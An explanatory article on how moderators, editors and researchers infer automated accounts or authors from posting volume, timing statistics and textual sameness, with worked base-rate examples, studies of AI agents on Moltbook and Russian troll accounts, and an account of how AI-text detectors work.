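# Posting volume and uniform style as evidence of automation on platforms, in journals and on preprint servers

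## What does it mean to flag an account or author as automated?

Flagging an account as automated means marking it as probably run by a machine, so that moderators or other users treat it differently. A typical example is a social media account that posts 100 times a day in similar words. Moderators usually cannot see what software, if any, runs the account, so they have to infer automation from the number of posts and their wording. Journal editors make the same kind of inference about a researcher who submits a paper every week, all written to the same formula. So do the staff of preprint servers, the public archives where researchers post papers before peer review.

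Ordinary users also treat frequent posting as a sign of automation. Botometer, a free service from Indiana University, scored accounts on Twitter (now X) for how bot-like they looked. In *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, Elmas (2026) studied more than a million checks that members of the public ran on it between 2020 and 2023. Users who labelled an account a bot often cited its posting rate. The median checked account had 6,461 lifetime tweets, against 3,993 in a background sample, but the checked accounts were also about twice as old, so they may not have posted faster.

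### Three claims in one word

A moderator who calls an account automated may mean that software does the posting, with no person deciding on each post, or that a language model wrote the text. The moderator may also mean that no person is responsible for the account, so nobody would correct a false post or take the blame for it. People tend to treat these as the same claim, but an account can easily fit one description without fitting the others.

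Suppose the account belongs to the editor of a local-history newsletter. She has written 2,000 short items over ten years, and a script picks one and posts it every 15 minutes, 96 a day. The posting is automated, but she wrote every item and her name is on the profile.

Suppose the account belongs to a man who argues about cycle lanes. For most of the day, he asks a chatbot for a reply to each post that annoys him, reads it and pastes it in by hand. A language model wrote the text, but no software posts it, and he stands behind every reply. He is an AI-assisted author, meaning a person who uses a language model to draft, translate or edit and who decides what to publish under their own name.

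A bakery could have an AI agent, a language model that can act through software, write and publish posts under the bakery's name. The agent follows the owner's instructions, and the owner is still responsible for the posts. Or a marketing firm could hire typists to pose in shifts as a retired nurse who does not exist, using a list of stock phrases. That account involves no posting software or language model, but a reader with a complaint has nobody to take it to.

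Accounts that look much the same from outside can differ widely in what they are. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 3,389 accounts that Reddit users had identified as bots. Most are long-lived and helpful, partly because covert bots tend to disappear before enough users have voted on them. The busiest bot on the site, Reddit's own AutoModerator, has commented more than 600 million times since 2015, and its name makes clear that it is automated. First Draft's *The not-so-simple science of social media 'bots'* describes several hundred Facebook users who repeatedly replied to posts by Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, with the same few words, like "brilliant" and "fantastic". A sociologist thought they were most likely bots, but the BBC found that they were real people, some of whom were pasting in scraps of broken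 code as a joke.

Researchers have not agreed on terms. Stefano Cresci told First Draft that he separates bots, which run purely on code, from trolls, people who often hide their identity to stir up discord, and cyborgs, accounts that mix automation with human intervention. "Social bot" is a looser term, and *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018) describes its use for various forms of automation on social media. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) point out that on a common definition, a social bot must not only be automated but also pass for human and push an agenda. Proving that software does the posting therefore does not prove the deception that worried people.

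With research papers, editors care who wrote the paper and, above all, who will take responsibility for it. Few would care whether a script uploaded the file. *AICID* (2026), a proposal for identifiers that would mark AI authors, starts from the rule that scientific authors must defend their claims, correct errors and accept the consequences of misconduct. It argues that this accountability breaks down when no record links an AI author to the human who deployed it. But a paper mill, a business that produces and sells fabricated or formulaic papers, can undermine accountability with human ghostwriters alone.

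Some platforms already treat automated posting separately from AI-written or repetitive text. Under its March 2026 scheme, Reddit puts an "App" label on accounts that use automation, asks suspicious accounts to confirm that a person is behind them, and lets each community set its own standards for AI-written text (Help Net Security, *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*, 2026). X's policy on fake activity, *Authenticity* (2025), bans unauthorised automation and near-identical repeated posts under separate headings, and holds users responsible for any outside application they allow to post for them.

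### What the signals measure

A volume signal measures how much an account or author produces in a period, such as posts per day or papers per year. A timing signal measures when posts appear, for instance how evenly they are spaced or whether they stop at night. A sameness signal measures how similar texts are to one another or to the typical output of language models. AI-text detectors, which are programs that score how likely it is that a model wrote a text, fall into this last group.

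Timing is the most direct evidence of whether software does the posting. *Autoreflection* (2026), a study of AI agents on Moltbook, a social network built for them, argues that no human is likely to post exactly on the hour and half-hour, around the clock, for a week. Irregular timing is much weaker evidence that a person is posting, since an agent's schedule also slips when its owner's laptop shuts down. Identical wording does not imply regular timing. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found 118 copies of one slogan on the same network, all from accounts with very irregular timing. Posting through an API, the channel that programs use to reach a platform, is not conclusive either, because people can use API keys themselves, as *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) notes.

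Uniform style is evidence about how a text was written, but weaker evidence than it seems. Long and Huang (2026), in *Manufactured Authenticity*, scored the descriptions of nearly a million cryptocurrency tokens for stock promotional phrases ("Introducing...", "seamless experience"). They note that the score measures wording, not authorship, since human writers and snippet libraries produce the same phrases as generative tools. Volume is the least specific signal, because it shows only how much was posted or published.

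Text generators made flagging by volume and style more attractive, because anyone can now produce a plausible reply or abstract in seconds. Moderators cannot read everything, and counting is much faster than reading. But generated text also made these signals less reliable. According to *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), older bots could be recognised by their heavy hashtags, repetitive positive words and simple replies, but generated text now defeats the traditional detectors that relied on such content. Platforms have meanwhile made it harder for outside researchers to get data on anything except content. Bot operators can use a model to vary their wording, while the man with the cycle lanes uses the same model to help write his replies, which now share a style with thousands of other people's.

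### How often a flag is right

Suppose a platform has 100,000 accounts and 2% of them are automated. This share is called the base rate. A rule based on posting volume and repeated wording correctly flags 80% of the automated accounts but also flags 3% of the human ones, which is its false positive rate.

The rule flags 1,600 of the 2,000 automated accounts and 2,940 of the 98,000 human ones, so about 35% of its 4,540 flags are correct. The 3% false positive rate is the share of humans who are flagged, not the share of flags that are wrong. Here 65% of flags are wrong because there are 49 times as many humans as automated accounts.

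The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the rule itself. It is how many times more often the signal appears among automated accounts than among humans, which here is 80% divided by 3%, or about 27. Doctors use the same ratio for diagnostic tests, and *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, stresses that it does not depend on how common the disease is. The base rate enters separately, as odds. Two automated accounts for every 98 humans gives odds of 0.0204, and multiplying by the likelihood ratio gives 0.544. The formula in *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* turns odds back into a share by dividing them by themselves plus one, which gives 0.544 / 1.544, or 35% again.

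If only the base rate changes, the same rule gives very different results:

| Base rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 400 | 2,985 | 12% |
| 2% | 1,600 | 2,940 | 35% |
| 5% | 4,000 | 2,850 | 58% |
| 20% | 16,000 | 2,400 | 87% |

The last two rows come close to a real dispute. Twitter's own disclosures put false or spam accounts below 5% of its daily users. *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?* (2026) compares that figure with higher industry estimates and warns that bot detection has substantial error. In May 2022 Elon Musk, who was trying to get out of buying the company, spoke of 20%. How far to trust a flag on Twitter that year depended on which estimate was closer to the truth. Where the base rate is known to be low, most flags can be wrong even if the model is fairly accurate. *Detecting and Characterizing Bots that Commit Code*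 (2020) estimated that 1% of the authors who commit code to software projects are bots, and calculated that a flag from a 90% accurate model would be right only 8.3% of the time.

Counting flags does not reveal the base rate either, because anyone who sets the threshold for a flag has to assume a base rate first. Gallwitz and Kreil make this objection to a large body of research that used Botometer to measure how many bots there are. They write that Botometer's ordinary score amounts to assuming that about half of all accounts are bots, and that a more conservative version assumes 15%, a figure taken from an earlier release of the tool without manual checks. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017), an early test by the team behind Botometer, reported a false positive rate of 15% and a miss rate of 11%, taking human annotators' judgement as the truth. A bot was therefore about six times as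 likely as a human to be flagged. At those rates, 86% of flags would be right if half of all accounts were automated, 51% if 15% were, and 11% if 2% were.

Easy text generation lowers the likelihood ratio in two ways. The rule catches a smaller share of bots when operators vary their wording, and it flags a larger share of humans when honest users write with chatbots. Suppose that in the 100,000-account example, the share of bots caught fell from 80% to 60% and the share of humans flagged rose from 3% to 6%. The likelihood ratio would drop from 27 to 10, and at a base rate of 2%, only 17% of flagged accounts would be bots.

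### A closer look or a ban

A flag that is right 35% of the time is too unreliable to justify a ban, but it is useful for choosing which accounts to review. About one in three flagged accounts will be automated, compared with one in fifty accounts overall.

The closer look then starts with a group in which automated accounts are more common. Suppose 90% of automated accounts and 5% of humans fail this second test. Of the accounts already flagged, 1,440 automated ones and 147 humans would fail it, so 91% of the accounts that fail both tests are automated. This works only if humans who fail the first test are no more likely than other humans to fail the second. A moderator who confirms the flag because the profile shows 100 similar posts a day has used the same evidence twice.

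The second test also has to address the right claim. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X adds liveness check to counter bots* that since October 2026 X has asked the owners of suspected bot accounts for a selfie video, or for a face or fingerprint scan on their phone. The newsletter editor and the bakery owner whose agent does all the writing and posting would both pass, because the check shows that a living person has access to the account but not who writes or posts.

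When a ban follows directly from the flag, all 2,940 humans in the example lose their accounts, and whether they get them back depends on the appeal. Discord, a chat platform, had this problem in 2026 with flags for harmful images. Its systems match uploaded images against known harmful material, and the company says a member of staff reviews every match while the user's uploads are paused. According to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026), a bug instead banned about 8,200 accounts and stopped the bans from lifting automatically. Constantin (2026) writes in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users whose Facebook or Instagram accounts Meta's AI deleted by mistake can often appeal only to more AI.

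Acting on the flag alone can be sensible when a mistake would do little harm. To separate people from scripts in the Botometer logs, Elmas removed every user who had ever made more than 500 queries in a day, and then every user who had made more than ten queries with a typical gap of under ten seconds. These filters may also have removed some people who made queries quickly or often, but the only consequence for them was exclusion from a dataset.

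Long and Huang suggest that platforms can act on a signal by publishing the observation, without deciding what caused it. Their example is a notice reading "This creator has launched 47 tokens in the past 5 days." This can be accurate whether a script, a model or a person launched the tokens. Long and Huang concede that such a notice could still stigmatise legitimate newcomers, and that users may put too much trust in anything without one.

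## How do systems read posting frequency and timing?

The simplest test sets a daily limit on posts and flags accounts that exceed it as suspected automation. Timing tests check when each post was made and look for patterns that a person could hardly produce by hand. Both kinds of test can run on public timestamps alone, so nobody has to read the posts.

### Posts per day

The best-known threshold is 50 posts a day, often called the Oxford rule. Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley (2016), in *Bots and Automation over Twitter during the U.S. Election*, collected tweets with hashtags about the presidential election from 1 to 9 November 2016. They classed an account as highly automated if it averaged at least 50 tweets a day with one of those hashtags, or 450 over the nine days.

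Roughly one in 900 accounts in the sample passed the limit (4,160 of about 3.7 million). These accounts produced nearly 18% of the 18.9 million tweets, or about 90 a day each. The top 20 accounts averaged more than 1,300 tweets a day, or one every 66 seconds around the clock. The average account in the sample tweeted about the election once every two days.

The rule counts only tweets with the chosen hashtags, so an account that tweeted 200 times a day about football and 40 times about the election would not qualify. Because the rule uses an average, an account could qualify by tweeting 450 times on election day and staying silent for the rest of the period. The counts may also be too low, because Twitter's free data feed supplied at most 1% of worldwide traffic and the collection hit that cap on election day.

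Kollanyi and colleagues acknowledged that extremely active people might reach their limit of 50 tweets a day, especially by retweeting, and that some bots tweet rarely while they wait for activation. They thought a person would find that pace very hard to keep up without some automation, but that probably not all of the 4,160 accounts were bots. Fifty tweets over 16 waking hours is about one every 19 minutes, and a retweet takes a click or two.

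Other researchers have set higher cut-offs. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), a group at the Atlantic Council that investigates disinformation, treated 72 posts a day as suspicious and more than 144 as highly suspicious. The lower figure is one post every ten minutes for 12 hours, and the higher is the same pace for 24 hours. By these cut-offs, the newsletter editor whose script posts 96 old items a day would be suspicious but not highly suspicious. The Oxford rule would not apply to her unless her local history posts touched on the election.

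None of these cut-offs came from measuring how many people exceed them, and some people do. A daily limit also misses automated accounts that post slowly. *The Moltbook Illusion*, a study of a social network for AI agents, found that agents with regular timing posted a median of 11.3 times a day, about twice the rate of those with irregular timing but less than a quarter of the Oxford limit.

### Minutes, seconds and hours

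One timing test uses only the minute or second at which each post appears. People rarely choose the second at which they post, so over a long history their posts should spread roughly evenly across the 60 seconds, and usually across the 60 minutes as well. Software on a timer tends to produce a different pattern, such as posts clustered at particular minutes or seconds.

If someone posts 720 times without regard to the minute of the hour, each of the 60 minutes should hold about 12 posts. Pearson's chi-squared statistic measures the departure from this even spread. For each minute, the difference between the actual and expected number of posts is squared and divided by the expected number, and the 60 results are added up. Posts scattered at random give a total near 59, and the total exceeds about 98 only once in a thousand times. A script that posts on the hour and half-hour puts 360 posts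 into each of two minutes and scores 20,880.

A score can also be too low. A script that posts every 61 minutes posts one minute later in the hour each time, so its 720 posts fall exactly 12 to each minute of the hour and it scores 0. Posts made at random times would score below about 31 only once in a thousand times, so posts spread this evenly are as suspicious as posts that cluster on the hour.

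Failing the test is good evidence that software released the posts, but a person may still have decided on each one. Someone who writes five posts on Sunday evening and schedules them for nine o'clock on the following mornings will also fail. People can also bunch their posts at certain minutes, such as when a lecture or television programme ends, so the seconds are a more reliable signal than the minutes. Passing is only weak evidence that a person released the posts, because a script that waits a random number of seconds before each post will spread them as evenly as a person does.

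Activity by hour of day is a coarser signal that relies on people sleeping. Discover's *Statistics catch Twitter bots in the act* quotes a study that compared personal, managed and bot-controlled accounts. Personal accounts grew busier through the day and peaked at 9pm. Managed accounts tweeted mostly between 9am and 6pm, with a dip at noon that the study attributed to lunch. Bot-controlled accounts had peaks scattered over the day, probably because they followed no daily routine.

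These curves describe whole groups, and a single account is much harder to interpret. A night-shift nurse's posting times look odd if she is assumed to work office hours, and an account shared by three colleagues in different time zones may post around the clock. Overnight silence doesn't rule out automation either, since an AI agent running on a laptop stops posting when its owner closes the laptop for the night.

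### The spread of the gaps

Most of the recent work measures the gaps between consecutive posts. If m is the mean gap and s is the standard deviation, or how far the gaps typically lie from the mean, then the coefficient of variation is c = s / m. Some researchers instead use burstiness, B = (s − m) / (s + m). This equals (c − 1) / (c + 1), so it gives the same information on a different scale. Posting at almost regular intervals has c near 0 and B near −1. If a post is equally likely at any moment, regardless of when the last one came, c is 1 and B is 0. B approaches 1 when posting is very bursty.

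Here are two accounts with six posts each:

| Gaps in minutes | m | s | c | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 30, 31, 29, 30 | 30 | 0.63 | 0.02 | −0.96 |
| 1, 2, 2, 5, 590 | 120 | 235 | 1.96 | 0.32 |

The first looks like a script with a slight delay, and the second like someone who got into an argument before bed and resumed it nearly ten hours later.

A few posts give only a rough value of c. With n gaps between posts, c cannot exceed the square root of n − 1, and it approaches that limit when one gap is much longer than the others. The limit for five gaps is 2, so the second account is already about as irregular as an account with six posts can be. Accounts with few posts may be unable to reach a threshold that suits accounts with hundreds.

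Both c and B also do not depend on the order of the gaps. Suppose a script alternates strictly between gaps of 10 and 50 minutes. The mean is 30 minutes and the standard deviation is 20, so c is 0.67. That value does not suggest especially regular posting, even though anyone who has seen one gap can predict the next.

Entropy, a measure of unpredictability, can detect this. It is calculated by sorting the gaps into ranges, multiplying each range's share of the gaps by the base-2 logarithm of that share, adding the results and reversing the sign. Entropy is 0 bits when all the gaps fall in one range and 3 bits when they are spread evenly over eight. The alternating script scores 1 bit, because its two gaps are equally common. If entropy is instead calculated for each gap given the previous one, the script scores 0.

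Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues (2012), in *Detecting Automation of Twitter Accounts*, used the entropy of the gaps between tweets in a system that sorted accounts into humans, bots and cyborgs. Their typical cyborg was a person who tweeted now and then while a program posted headlines from a news feed on the same account. The system also based its classification on signs of spam and on account properties such as the device used.

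Chu and colleagues labelled 6,000 accounts by hand, 2,000 of each type, to build and test their system. They labelled an account human if its tweets showed original and specific writing. Signs of a bot included automatic feeds, duplicate tweets, spam links, mass following and a history made up entirely of retweets. The labels therefore combined judgements about what was posting the tweets and what the tweets were like, so a person who only ever retweeted could be labelled a bot. They also discarded accounts they found too hard to classify, so the labelled set contains the easier cases.

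### Opposite readings on Moltbook

Researchers had an unusual chance to try these measures on Moltbook in 2026. Its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes them on a schedule. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that an agent goes through a checklist each time it wakes, and may then browse, post, comment or vote. An agent should therefore post at fairly regular intervals unless its owner tells it to post immediately.

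*The Moltbook Illusion* based its method on that difference. It computed c for the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, about 18% of those that had posted or commented. It excluded comments because agents often comment in reaction to others. It classed 15.3% of the agents as autonomous, with c below 0.5, and 54.8% as human-influenced, with c above 1. The median c was 1.08.

In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) applied the same statistic to the 100 most active agents still running near the end of a 40-day collection. Of these, 99 were irregular (c of 0.7 or more). The median gaps were under four minutes. They took this as a clear sign of automation, though many of these agents would count as human-influenced on the other scale.

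| c | B | *The Moltbook Illusion* | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.3 | below −0.54 | very regular, autonomous | highly regular |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | −0.54 to −0.33 | regular, autonomous | moderate |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | −0.33 to −0.18 | mixed | moderate |
| 0.7 to 1 | −0.18 to 0 | mixed | irregular, sign of automation |
| above 1 | above 0 | irregular, human-influenced | irregular, sign of automation |

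The studies conflict partly because they measured different things. *The Moltbook Illusion* used only posts and dropped gaps under one second, which it treated as duplicate submissions. Zerhoudi and colleagues also counted comments and kept the very short gaps. According to Luo and colleagues, Moltbook nominally limited agents to one post every 30 minutes, so if the cap held, gaps of a few minutes must come mainly from comments. The samples also differ, and the 100 busiest agents on a network are unlikely to resemble the thousands of others.

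The larger problem is that c is a ratio, so it does not show how long the gaps are. If every minute in the second account of the worked example became a hundredth of a second, the gaps would be 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.05 and 5.9 seconds, and c would still be 1.96. A person could have produced the original timing, but no person could type fast enough to produce the new one. Zerhoudi and colleagues based their conclusion on speed as well as irregularity. Their busiest agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, and 26% of all the gaps they pooled were shorter than one second.

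They also tested whether the pooled gaps fit an exponential distribution, which is what random, independent actions at a steady rate would produce. The fit was very poor, with the observed and predicted shares of gaps below a given length differing by as much as 42 percentage points. This result is weaker evidence than it appears, because agents that each act at random but at different speeds will also fail the test once their gaps are pooled. The gaps of under a second are much better evidence.

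#### Regular agents that look irregular

Irregular timing is only weak evidence that a person is posting, although clockwork timing is strong evidence of software. An agent can act off schedule because the laptop it runs on shuts down. *Autoreflection* lists other reasons, such as a mention by another agent, a retry after the network refuses a request, or an owner who has run out of paid model usage. An agent can also wake on time and choose not to post.

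An agent that sometimes chooses not to post can have a high c, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts, even if no person interferes. Suppose an agent wakes at exact intervals and posts with probability p each time, whatever it did before. Its gaps are whole multiples of the interval, and c is the square root of 1 − p. An agent that posts on half its wake-ups has a c of 0.71. To stay below 0.5 and be classified as autonomous, it has to post on more than three-quarters of its wake-ups.

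A change of schedule has the same effect. *The Moltbook Illusion* gives four hours as the minimum time between an agent's checks of the network, while Zerhoudi and colleagues describe a default of 30 minutes. They also found that Moltbook changed its instructions to agents six times in the 40 days, which may explain the difference. An agent that followed both schedules exactly, with equal numbers of four-hour and half-hour gaps, would have a c of 0.78.

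#### The shutdown as a check

*The Moltbook Illusion* had no list of agents known to be acting alone or under a person's direction, and it found no link between an agent's timing and content signs such as promotional wording. Its main check on the timing measure was therefore an unplanned outage. After a security breach on 31 January 2026, Moltbook went offline for what the paper calls 44 hours, then required every owner to log their agent in again. Owners who were actively prompting their agents should have noticed first. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

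The direction of the result fits the theory, but the check has several weaknesses. The paper's own timestamps put the shutdown at about 68 hours. The 36.9% is hard to reconcile with the 54.8% that the paper elsewhere reports as irregular, and the contrast is smaller against 54.8%. The paper also reports that 47.9% of active agents looked autonomous between 3 and 6 February. It attributes this to scheduled agents coming back before their owners re-engaged, which is the reverse of its account of the first six hours.

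The outage may also have created some of the irregularity. If an agent posted exactly every four hours, with 40 such gaps and one 68-hour gap while the network was down, its mean gap would be 5.6 hours and its standard deviation 9.9, so c would be about 1.8, well into the human-influenced range. *The Moltbook Illusion* describes removing gaps of under a second but does not mention removing the gap caused by the shutdown. Agents that returned within six hours were probably more likely than later arrivals to have posted before the breach, so a larger share of them would have that long gap.

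The paper's results for shorter windows support the same conclusion. Between 7 and 10 February, after the restart, 39.3% of agents looked autonomous, compared with 15.3% over the full fourteen days. The paper's explanation, that short windows hide irregularity, is probably also true. Either way, the share of agents that count as autonomous depends heavily on the dates chosen.

#### Speed and coordination

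Very short gaps between posts are stronger evidence than c that software is posting. *Autoreflection* examined an agent called eudaemon_0, which made 6,224 comments in eleven calendar days. Nearly half its comments came within five seconds of the one before. Its fastest pair of long comments, 704 and 763 characters, appeared less than a thousandth of a second apart. Nobody can type or paste at that speed. A person could still have told the agent what to write about, or approved a batch of comments before the agent sent them.

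The time between comments from different accounts can reveal coordination that each account's own posting pattern does not show. *The Moltbook Illusion* found that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in its first period of data, almost all on 5 February. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. The paper attributes the four accounts to a single operator. Their comments were more varied than usual, which weakens that claim, though several operators sharing a script would fit both the short gaps and the varied comments.

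A marketplace where AI agents hire people allows a rare independent check on timing as a sign of automation, because its server records how each job advert arrived. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* compared 99 adverts that came through channels for programs with 204 that came through the website. In the program channels, 41.8% of consecutive adverts were less than 60 seconds apart, against 16.7% on the website. Short gaps were about 2.5 times as common where software was probably involved, far below the likelihood ratio of 27 in the earlier example. Consecutive adverts in a channel could come from different accounts, so these gaps describe the channel better than any one advertiser. The busiest single account was more telling, as it posted 20 adverts with a median gap of 28 seconds.

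### Trolls on a timer

Accounts that post at regular times may still be run by people. In 2018 and 2019 Twitter released the tweets of 3,843 accounts that it linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company alleged to pay people to post propaganda. In *Russian trolls speaking Russian*, Vesselkov, Finley and Vankka (2020) studied the half of the tweets that were in Russian and computed B for each account with at least 30 tweets in a year.

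At least 95% of the troll accounts had a B below 0, meaning they posted more regularly than they would have by chance. Vesselkov and colleagues give a B of 0.2 to 0.4 as typical for ordinary Twitter users, which corresponds to a c of 1.5 to 2.3. The median troll account had a B of −0.73 (a c of about 0.16) in 2014, −0.38 (0.45) in 2015 and −0.36 (0.47) in 2016. By the Moltbook cut-offs, the median account would have counted as autonomous in all three years.

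The exact lengths of the gaps between posts also suggested that the accounts used software. The most common gaps were generally multiples of three minutes in 2014, and clustered around multiples of 20 minutes in 2015 and 30 minutes in 2016 and 2017. For 2015, Vesselkov and colleagues counted the gaps within a four-minute band around each multiple of 20 minutes. Random settings would put 20% of an account's gaps in these bands, but about 47% of accounts had a larger share there. The researchers concluded that some trolls used the same tools with the same or similar settings.

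But the share of an account's tweets that matched such a schedule rarely exceeded half. Vesselkov and colleagues took this as a sign that the trolls also tweeted by hand or occasionally changed the settings. If so, these were people who used timers for part of their work, much like Chu's cyborgs, and a timing test that caught them would correctly detect the software but would not show that the accounts ran without human control. Twitter has not explained how it found the accounts. If regular timing helped it identify them, the 95% figure partly reflects how they were selected, and trolls who posted entirely by hand may be missing from the data.

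## How is sameness of text measured, and whom does it misjudge?

Posting times can show that software released a post, but not who or what wrote it. To investigate that, moderators and editors compare the wording with other text. Comparing it with the author's other texts reveals recycling, and comparing it with texts from other accounts reveals copying or coordination. AI-text detectors compare it with typical model output.

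An account can fail one comparison and pass the rest. The newsletter editor has 2,000 items and posts 96 a day, so after three weeks her script only repeats earlier posts. But nobody else posts those items, and she wrote them without a model. The man who argues about cycle lanes never posts the same reply twice, but a chatbot wrote his replies and they all resemble its usual output.

### Reused wording

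The usual way to find near-duplicates is to cut each text into overlapping runs of a few words and count how many runs two texts share. Here are two posts that differ by one word:

- The council closed the cycle lane on Mill Road today
- The council closed the cycle lane on Station Road today

Each post has ten words and so eight runs of three words. Five runs appear in both posts, and the other three in each contain the street name. The posts therefore share 5 of 11 different runs, an overlap of 0.45. This ratio, the Jaccard index, is 1 when two texts share all their runs and 0 when they share none. With seven-word runs, the same two posts share one run out of seven and score 0.14. Longer runs are less likely to match on stock phrases, but one changed word changes more of them.

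A paraphrase such as "Cyclists lost their route along Mill Road this morning" shares no three-word run with the first post and scores 0. Comparing embeddings can catch it. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between two lists, calculated by multiplying them entry by entry, adding the results and dividing by the product of their lengths as vectors. For the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and each length is 5, so the cosine is 24 / 25, or 0.96. But two neighbours who independently complain about the same closure will also score high.

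Citron and Ginsparg (2014), in *Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus*, compared the seven-word runs in about 757,000 papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between 1991 and 2012. They stored a sample of each paper's runs and dropped the most common ones, so 100 matches meant roughly 35 shared sentences. About 100,000 pairs of papers with a shared author had at least that many matches. Authors reused their own text about ten times as often as text from papers they cited, and about a hundred times as often as text from uncited papers by others.

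Much of this was normal practice. Physics students put their published articles into their theses, and conference papers often repeat journal articles. About 7% of papers whose authors described them as reviews, theses, proceedings and the like shared at least half of their runs with other papers, compared with fewer than 0.6% of the rest.

Citron and Ginsparg also compared two unnamed authors who had submitted 177 and 174 papers over the same twelve and a half years, or about 1.2 a month each. One had reused published text in only six of their 217 papers in the whole collection. The other copied habitually, sometimes from other people. Comparing their texts easily distinguished the two, which submission volume could not have done. The copying did not require a language model, since all these papers predate ChatGPT by a decade.

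### Accounts that act alike

The same measures can compare text across accounts, and they would find the 118 copies of one slogan on Moltbook. They are much less useful once an operator has a model reword every post. Cresci and colleagues (2016) compared accounts by their actions rather than their text in *DNA-inspired online behavioral modeling and its application to spambot detection*.

They turned each account's history into a string with one letter per action, by analogy with DNA. If A stands for an original tweet, C for a reply and T for a retweet, an account that tweets, replies twice and then retweets becomes ACCT. The next step is to find the longest unbroken stretch that a group of accounts has in common. Here are four accounts with eight actions each:

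| Account | Actions |
|---|---|
| 1 | CTTATTAC |
| 2 | ATTATTAA |
| 3 | TTATTATC |
| 4 | ACCATCAC |

The longest stretch that any two accounts share is TTATTA, which has six letters. Accounts 1, 2 and 3 all contain it, so the longest stretch that any three share also has six letters. The longest stretch that all four share is AT, which has two.

Cresci and colleagues measured the longest shared stretch for every group size, from two accounts up to the whole set. Its length cannot rise as the group grows. Among ordinary accounts, a long shared stretch soon becomes unlikely. In both sets of spambots they studied, the length dropped suddenly only when the group size came close to the full number of bots. *Social Fingerprinting* (2017), a later paper on the method, adds that the search time grows only in proportion to the total length of the strings, which makes large groups practical.

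Comparing accounts by their sequences of actions finds those that follow the same script, whatever their wording. It can also match people who use a platform in one simple way. A thousand fans who only retweet all have the string TTTTTT, with one T per retweet, and match perfectly even though nobody coordinates them. An intricate shared pattern is better evidence, but it still shows only that the accounts follow the same routine.

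### How AI-text detectors work

The older kind of detector measures how predictable a text is. A language model writes by giving a probability to each possible next word, or part of a word, and usually choosing a likely one. A detector can run a finished text through a model and record the probability the model gives each word. Text written by a model tends to contain more high-probability words than human writing does.

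Perplexity turns those probabilities into one number. Suppose a model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their base-2 logarithms are −1, −2, −1 and −2, which average −1.5, so the perplexity is 2 to the power 1.5, or 2.8. This is equivalent to choosing among 2.8 equally likely words each time. A second text with probabilities of 1/2, 1/64, 1/4 and 1/32 has a perplexity of 11.3. If the detector flags anything below 5, it flags the first text but not the second.

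People also write predictable sentences, which is a problem for detectors. Binoculars, a free detector, allows for this by comparing the perplexity that two different models give to the text. DetectGPT makes small changes to the text and checks how far its probability falls. GPTZero, a commercial detector, also measures how much predictability varies over the course of a text. Its makers call this burstiness, which is unrelated to the burstiness of posting times.

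Pangram, another commercial detector, is a classifier, a neural network trained to separate labelled human and AI texts, and does not use perplexity. The company has language models write a counterpart to each human text. *DAMAGE* (2025), a paper on the company's methods, gives the example of a business review. The prompt asks for a review of the same business, with the same star rating and about the same length, so the classifier cannot learn to rely on topic or length. The company then looks for human texts that the classifier wrongly flags and retrains it on them. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), the company's own paper, put the classifier's accuracy at 99%.

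Some of the differences that detectors pick up are easy to measure. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, scored about 45,000 human and machine-written texts on 14 simple features, such as sentence length and punctuation. A basic classifier using only these features was more than 90% accurate for seven of the eight models tested and about 79% for the eighth. The most reliable features were entropy, here how evenly a text spreads its use of words, and lexical diversity, the variety of its vocabulary. Machine-written texts were more varied than human ones on both, and the kind of variety was similar from text to text. Repeated words may therefore suggest a human writer rather than a machine.

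When an editor accuses an author of copying, both can read the copied source. Chambers and Kelley (2026) point out in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* that an AI-text detector provides no comparable source. It gives a score that the author cannot check against anything.

### Estimating AI use in a population

Language models overuse certain words, such as "delves", and researchers can count these without judging any single text. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2024) searched more than 15 million biomedical abstracts for words that had suddenly become more common, and concluded that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of those published in 2024.

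Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) refined the method in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*. For example, based on the trend from 2018 to 2022, 33% of abstracts would be expected to contain the word "these" in December 2025 if language models did not exist, but 50% did. The 17-percentage-point gap is a minimum for the share of abstracts written with a model's help.

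Treating the 50% as a mixture gives a higher minimum. If b is the share of abstracts written with a model's help and m is the share of those that contain "these", then 0.50 = (1 − b) × 0.33 + b × m, so b = 0.17 / (m − 0.33). The value of m is unknown, but it cannot exceed 1, so b is at least 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%.

A larger set of such words gives a higher minimum, which comes close to the true share if nearly every model-assisted paper contains at least one of them. With this method, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers from December 2025 involved a model. In their simulations, the method recovered the true share to within two percentage points.

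*Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) checked whether such rises are real by applying a similar calculation to "red", "blue" and "yellow", which language models would not be expected to favour. The excess was only 0.6% of papers in 2024.

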